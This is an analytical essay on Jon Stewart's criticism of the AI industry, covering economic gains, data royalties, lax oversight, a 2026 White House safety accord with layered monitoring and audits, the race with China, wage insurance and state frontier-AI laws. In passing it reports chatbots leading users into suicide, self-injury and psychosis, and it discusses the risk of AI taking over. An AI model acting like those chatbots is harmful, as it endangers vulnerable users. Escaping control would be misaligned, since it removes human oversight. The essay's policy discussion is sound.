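Beneath the props and insults, the serious point of Stewart's November 30 monologue on Nvidia was that a company the country can't do without can get away with more than other companies can. Jensen Huang had lost his job as the chipmaker's chief executive and got it back within days, and Stewart asked why society was bending its rules for "this one company." As AV Club recounts, television pundits had answered that the American economy needs Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance had invoked the race with China. Stewart pointed out that the arrangement also depends on Taiwan, where the chips come from.

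### Who gets the gains

Stewart starts with data when he explains how the money moves upward. He told Acemoglu and Autor that AI is "a human expertise laundering machine." He said a songwriter gets a royalty when somebody uses the song, but AI companies train on everyone's work, replace some of the people who made it and keep the payment.

Autor had compared AI companies' use of online work to the enclosure of common land in England, a comparison he credited to an Oxford economist's book, *The Means of Prediction*. English lords fenced off the commons and farmed the land for themselves, which may have been more efficient but ruined the commoners. AI companies leave the writing and pictures on the internet, but the people who made them now have to compete with their own work. Autor also compared the present to the days of Napster, which people used to copy music for free before streaming companies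 began paying small royalties. Acemoglu said a difference is that consumers did the copying then, whereas the most powerful corporations in history do it now.

Acemoglu also thought that not paying for data would make AI less useful to workers. A tool that helps a new electrician do expert work needs records of how the best electricians handle the hardest problems, and nobody will produce those records for free. This is a better argument for payment than Stewart's, because royalties spread over millions of people would probably be too small to replace anyone's wages. Stewart also doubts that money would be enough. In June he said that "people need to be needed" and asked Slobodian whether a royalty would satisfy people whom society no longer needs.

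Stewart also claimed that productivity always outstrips wages. Autor corrected him, saying this wasn't true until the mid-1970s. Acemoglu said that from the 1940s until then, wages in the United States and Europe had grown faster than productivity, and workers without a college degree had gained faster than managers. Stewart accepted this and limited his claim to the last fifty years. The correction helps his argument, because thirty years of wages growing faster than productivity suggest that the lag isn't inevitable and depends partly on choices.

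Autor mainly disputed that AI companies need to displace anybody. He said they could also earn their money by making health care, transportation and education more productive, and that people in poor countries could get medical and engineering expertise they now lack. He reminded Stewart that people are far richer than they were 200 years ago, despite wrenching transitions. Stewart replied that this may be good for humans without being good for workers, and that a rising tide doesn't help you if you don't have a boat. He conceded that globalization had been good for many workers in the Global South. Acemoglu agreed that better uses of AI exist but thought the industry was squandering them.

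Nvidia's profits are large, and most of its revenue comes from data centers. But that revenue is money other companies spend on building AI, so it doesn't show that any company has yet raised its profits by using AI to spend less on wages. The evidence on pay is mixed.

Users also benefit. In October 2025 Stewart guessed that about 3% of OpenAI's users paid and asked Hinton where the money was. Hinton said it was mainly speculation. If Stewart's guess was roughly right, nearly all users were getting the product for free while investors covered the cost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gains simply go to people at the top.

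Those investors may never get their money back. Acemoglu expects AI to improve more slowly than they are counting on, and he expects many of them to lose a lot as a result. Stewart thinks the public would pay for those losses too. He asked Slobodian whether anyone believed the government wouldn't use tax money to bail out the AI companies if the bubble popped, and Slobodian said there was "no way." That's a reasonable fear after the 2008 bailouts, though a company as profitable as Nvidia would need rescuing much less than one that depends on investors' money.

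## What he wants government to do

Stewart wants elected officials to oversee the AI industry, slow it down and get the public a share of the money. He has little faith that the government will control AI companies while they are doing well, though he expects it to rescue them if they fail. He thinks many officials don't understand AI, and that the industry spends heavily to keep them from regulating it.

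### Why he thinks oversight is failing

In his April 2024 monologue, TheWrap recounts, Stewart played clips of elected officials who seemed to know little about AI. He made the same complaint to Geoffrey Hinton in October 2025, joking that if Hinton thought Stewart was clueless, he should meet "a couple of 80 year old senators." According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton replied that they weren't so bad and that Bernie Sanders was getting the idea.

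Lawmakers' ignorance of AI is the weaker complaint, because people can learn. Stewart began that interview by calling AI "a slightly more flattering search engine," and he seemed to understand it much better by the end. Congress can also delegate decisions that require expertise, as it does with drug trials, which hardly any of its members could judge and which it leaves to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

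Stewart told Hinton that the money flowing into Washington was there to keep politicians from regulating AI. In April 2026, he described the problem to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor as "a perpetual motion machine" in which investors put trillions of dollars into a new technology and the companies spend part of the profits on political power. He had been shocked to see tech companies in the front row at a presidential inauguration. Acemoglu replied that nobody knew whether the companies owned the government or Trump owned the companies.

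Stewart also complained to Hinton that Congress has no committee dedicated to emerging technologies, though he acknowledged it has one for science, space and technology. He thought Congress should take AI as seriously as nuclear energy. But a new committee wouldn't do much to limit the influence of money, since the same lobbyists would lobby it too.

After reading about chatbots leading people into suicide, self-injury and psychosis, Stewart asked why companies had released them without some version of FDA testing. This is his better suggestion, and the closest he comes to describing a regulatory system. A drug company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the FDA can refuse to approve it. Chatbots would fit that system awkwardly, because a drug has a stated use and a fixed formula, while people use chatbots for almost anything and companies keep changing them.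 Still, a regulator could at least require companies to test how a model responds to suicidal users before releasing it.

Talking to his staff after the interview, Stewart guessed that people would coordinate on AI only "after Skynet," the system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

### What Khan could and couldn't do

Lina Khan was a more encouraging guest in April 2024, because she ran the FTC, which already had some power over these companies. She told Stewart that existing laws contain no exemption for AI. She also explained that a monopoly can get away with treating its customers badly because they have nowhere else to go. That January, the FTC had opened an inquiry into the deals that tie Microsoft, Amazon and Google to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. When Stewart mentioned that Apple had asked him not to interview her, Khan said it showed the danger of giving a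 few companies so much power over decisions.

The FTC's powers only partly match what Stewart wants. The agency can sue companies that deceive their customers or unfairly shut out competitors, and it can try to stop mergers, but it can't make an employer keep its staff. More competition might even speed up displacement, since competing companies would charge less for software that replaces workers, and sell more of it, than a monopolist would. Antitrust is more useful against Stewart's other worry, that a handful of companies will collect most of the gains.

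### The accord and the conflict of interest

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

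1. The company monitors its models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and makes sure they don't break into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text creates no new legal requirements but leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*,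 reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Welch reports that Jordan Klepper hosted the September 30 episode of The Daily Show that mocked the summit. Stewart followed on October 5, opening with clips of executives predicting the end of poverty, disease and drudgery, then stammering when the subject turned to jobs. He then criticized the accord.

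Trump had told reporters that the companies were "gonna self-police" and that it would work out very well. Stewart asked whether they had given him millions of dollars, then pretended someone was telling him they had. *Jon Stewart Exposes Donald Trump's Potentially World-Ending Grift* (Boyle, 2026) backs up the joke with Musk's $290 million in donations toward Trump's 2024 campaign and Trump's trades in Nvidia and Microsoft shares. A White House spokesperson said the portfolio posed no conflict of interest and that neither Trump nor his family could influence how it was invested. The donations are a good reason for suspicion, but they don't show why Trump chose this policy. He might have chosen it anyway, because he wants American companies to beat China's.

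Trump also said that "seriously high-IQ people" would be watching over each other. Stewart replied sarcastically that such people would never have trouble keeping one another within moral and legal lines, and gave the 2008 financial crisis as an example. It is a good comparison because the people involved in the crisis were smart enough but had the wrong incentives. Banks paid the rating agencies that judged whether their mortgage securities were safe, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

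Stewart's conflict-of-interest objection is a strong one. A company that finds a serious problem in a new model has to choose between releasing it anyway and delaying while a rival gets ahead. If its duty is only morally binding, the company is most likely to break it when keeping it would cost a lot of money. The accord's outside auditor makes it somewhat better than pure self-regulation, which Stewart overlooks when he asks about "people" regulating themselves. But an auditor isn't much use if the company can ignore the findings and the government can't punish it for doing so.

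Stewart's alternative was to "just fucking slow this down." AV Club mentions a purported 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. Even a tenth of that risk would be a very good reason not to hurry.

Some people inside the industry partly agree with him. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stewart goes further than the signatories because he wants someone to actually slow development.

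### The argument that China will win

Stewart played clips of Republicans saying that the United States can't slow down because of China. Boyle reports that Senator Ted Cruz said there *are* going to be killer robots and that he would rather they be American than Chinese. AV Club quotes him as saying "If there are going to be killer robots," which is less fatalistic. Stewart suggested a third option, "No killer robots. Maybe?"

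It's a good joke, but it avoids the hard part of the argument. AI could matter enormously to military power, hacking and economic growth, and the American lead may be small. Hinton told Stewart in 2025 that the US was ahead of China "but not by nearly as much as it thought." If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies carried on, an authoritarian government might end up controlling the most powerful AI, and the US would have less leverage to demand that anyone build it safely. A country can decide not to build killer robots, but it can't by itself keep other countries from building them.

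In April, Stewart had asked Acemoglu whether the companies could now threaten to leave if anyone tried to regulate or tax them. Acemoglu said it was false that AI can't be regulated, and that "China proves it." According to the transcript from The Singju Post, he cited the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which he called completely subservient to the Communist Party. He didn't approve of what China does with this control, but he argued that a democracy could also bring its companies into line with its own priorities.

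That shows that regulation is possible, and it casts doubt on the claim that any regulation means losing to China. It doesn't show that slowing down is safe, because a government can control what its chatbots say and who runs its companies while still pushing those companies to build more powerful AI as fast as they can.

Hinton's reply suggests how Stewart might get his third option. Stewart had told Hinton he thought China had more controls on AI than the US did. Hinton had recently met a member of China's Politburo, an engineer by training, and had come away more hopeful about the risk of AI itself taking over. He doubted that countries would help each other make AI smarter, but he expected them to cooperate on stopping it from taking over, because no government wants that to happen anywhere. He thought Europe and China would have to lead, since the US would not for another three and a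 half years.

Hinton's prediction might be too hopeful. Methods for keeping AI under control could also make it more useful, which would give a country a reason to keep them secret. An agreement to slow down would be even harder, because each side would have to check that the other was complying.

The arms race argument is also much stronger against a pause than against oversight. An outside audit doesn't have to delay development by a year, and the six companies have already promised to have one. The argument is even weaker against helping displaced workers, because topping up the wages of former call center workers wouldn't make anyone lose the race.

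### Remedies for workers

Acemoglu and Autor gave Stewart four economic proposals, and he liked all of them in the end. The simplest is wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. Unlike unemployment insurance, it pays people after they return to work.

In Autor's example, somebody loses a job that paid $25 an hour and can only find one at $15. The program covers half of the $10 gap, so the worker makes $20 an hour. Autor said the payments could last up to two years and reach $8,000. If $8,000 is the total, the money runs out after 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work, and pay falls back to $15 unless the worker has found a better-paying job.

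Autor said an experiment under Obama had paid for itself. The program dates from a 2002 law, under George W. Bush, and was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It later covered workers aged 50 or older whose new jobs paid less than $50,000 a year. It made up half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. The worker in Autor's example would reach that cap after 50 weeks. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022.

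*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) supports Autor's view. It compared workers on either side of the age cutoff for eligibility. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the program paid for itself even on conservative assumptions.

Stewart's answer was "I'm in. I like it." He was right to like it, but the program doesn't fit AI very well yet. AI seems to be hurting young people who can't get a first job, and they have no old wage to insure. A software developer whose pay falls from $120,000 to $70,000 would have earned too much to qualify under the old income limit. In Acemoglu's "Armageddon," a subsidy for taking another job would do little for people who couldn't find one.

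Acemoglu proposed taxing labor less relative to capital. He said the US taxes labor heavily and subsidizes capital, which pushes companies toward automation. Suppose a worker and a program can each do a task for $100 before tax. If taxes add $25 to the worker's cost and $5 to the program's, the company will buy the program even though it is no better at the task. Stewart worried that the companies' political power would get in the way, but he later said he liked the idea and that "the pendulum needs to swing back." But a tax on capital can also fall on equipment that helps workers do more.

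Autor also wanted AI companies to pay people for their data, and to pay again each time they reuse it. He said that existing copyright law was written without AI in mind and that Congress should change it. People at Google had told him that they knew how to run such a payment system but had no incentive to. Stewart readily agreed, having just made the comparison with songwriters' royalties himself. Autor rejected the complaint, which he attributed to Altman, that paying for intellectual property would put the companies out of business. He said that a company that can't afford its inputs is admitting that it doesn't produce anything of value.

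Stewart was most doubtful about universal basic capital, a publicly provided stake in company shares for every citizen. In Autor's version, each child would get shares at birth but could not spend them until 18. The shares would carry votes, which people might keep after selling the shares. Most people depend almost entirely on their labor for income, so owning shares would protect them if labor lost value. Stewart called the idea "Benjamin Button Social Security," after the film character who ages backward.

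Stewart pointed out that companies won't even give shares to their own employees, and asked whether the government was going to give away parts of private companies. When Autor said the government could buy the shares, Stewart said he was "feeling a little better," and soon he loved the idea. He said the country had given these companies stability, subsidies and investment without asking for a "vig," a bookmaker's cut. He thought the American people should be the house and "there should be a rake," the share of each poker pot that a casino keeps.

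Stewart seems to want the government to take a rake, meaning a cut it doesn't pay for, through a tax or in exchange for public support. But he was reassured by the purchase of shares, which is different. If the government pays the market price, the public gets an ordinary investment and the companies give up nothing.

Autor compared the plan to the "Trump accounts" that Congress created in 2025, which start with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 through 2028. If that grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18, which is not much protection against losing a career. Founders with special shares might also still outvote the new shareholders. A child who gets shares in 2027 can't cash them in until 2045, too late to help anyone AI displaces before then.

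Acemoglu supported broader ownership in addition to a working labor market, but feared that a society living on payments from a few celebrated creators would have two tiers. Stewart said society already has two tiers. He also objected to calling money spent on poor communities "handouts", since he considers it an investment.

### The law in December 2026

State law already goes further than the accord in one respect: states can enforce it. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main rules for large developers of advanced AI:

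| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the fine alone probably won't deter these developers. The Illinois audits address Stewart's conflict-of-interest objection more directly, because they turn a promise the companies made in the accord into a legal duty.

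The federal arrangements are voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let officials examine new models for national security risks before release. In August, the White House and several companies discussed a framework for such reviews but had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). This is the nearest federal equivalent to the drug-style testing that Stewart asked Hinton about, but a voluntary agreement doesn't let officials keep a chatbot off the market as the FDA can a drug.

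These measures mainly concern safety and disclosure. They begin to address Stewart's complaint about oversight but leave his complaints about jobs and gains almost untouched. A company could publish its framework, pass its audit, report every incident on time and still replace its whole customer service department. None of the three state laws would make it pay the displaced workers or share its profits.

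Stewart's proposals are vague, though he praised Acemoglu and Autor for offering specific ideas and complained that politicians offer mostly platitudes. Neither Boyle nor AV Club reports him saying how long a slowdown should last, which models it should cover or who would enforce it. He also doesn't say how large his rake should be, and a 1% cut of the companies' profits would be a very different policy from a 30% cut.
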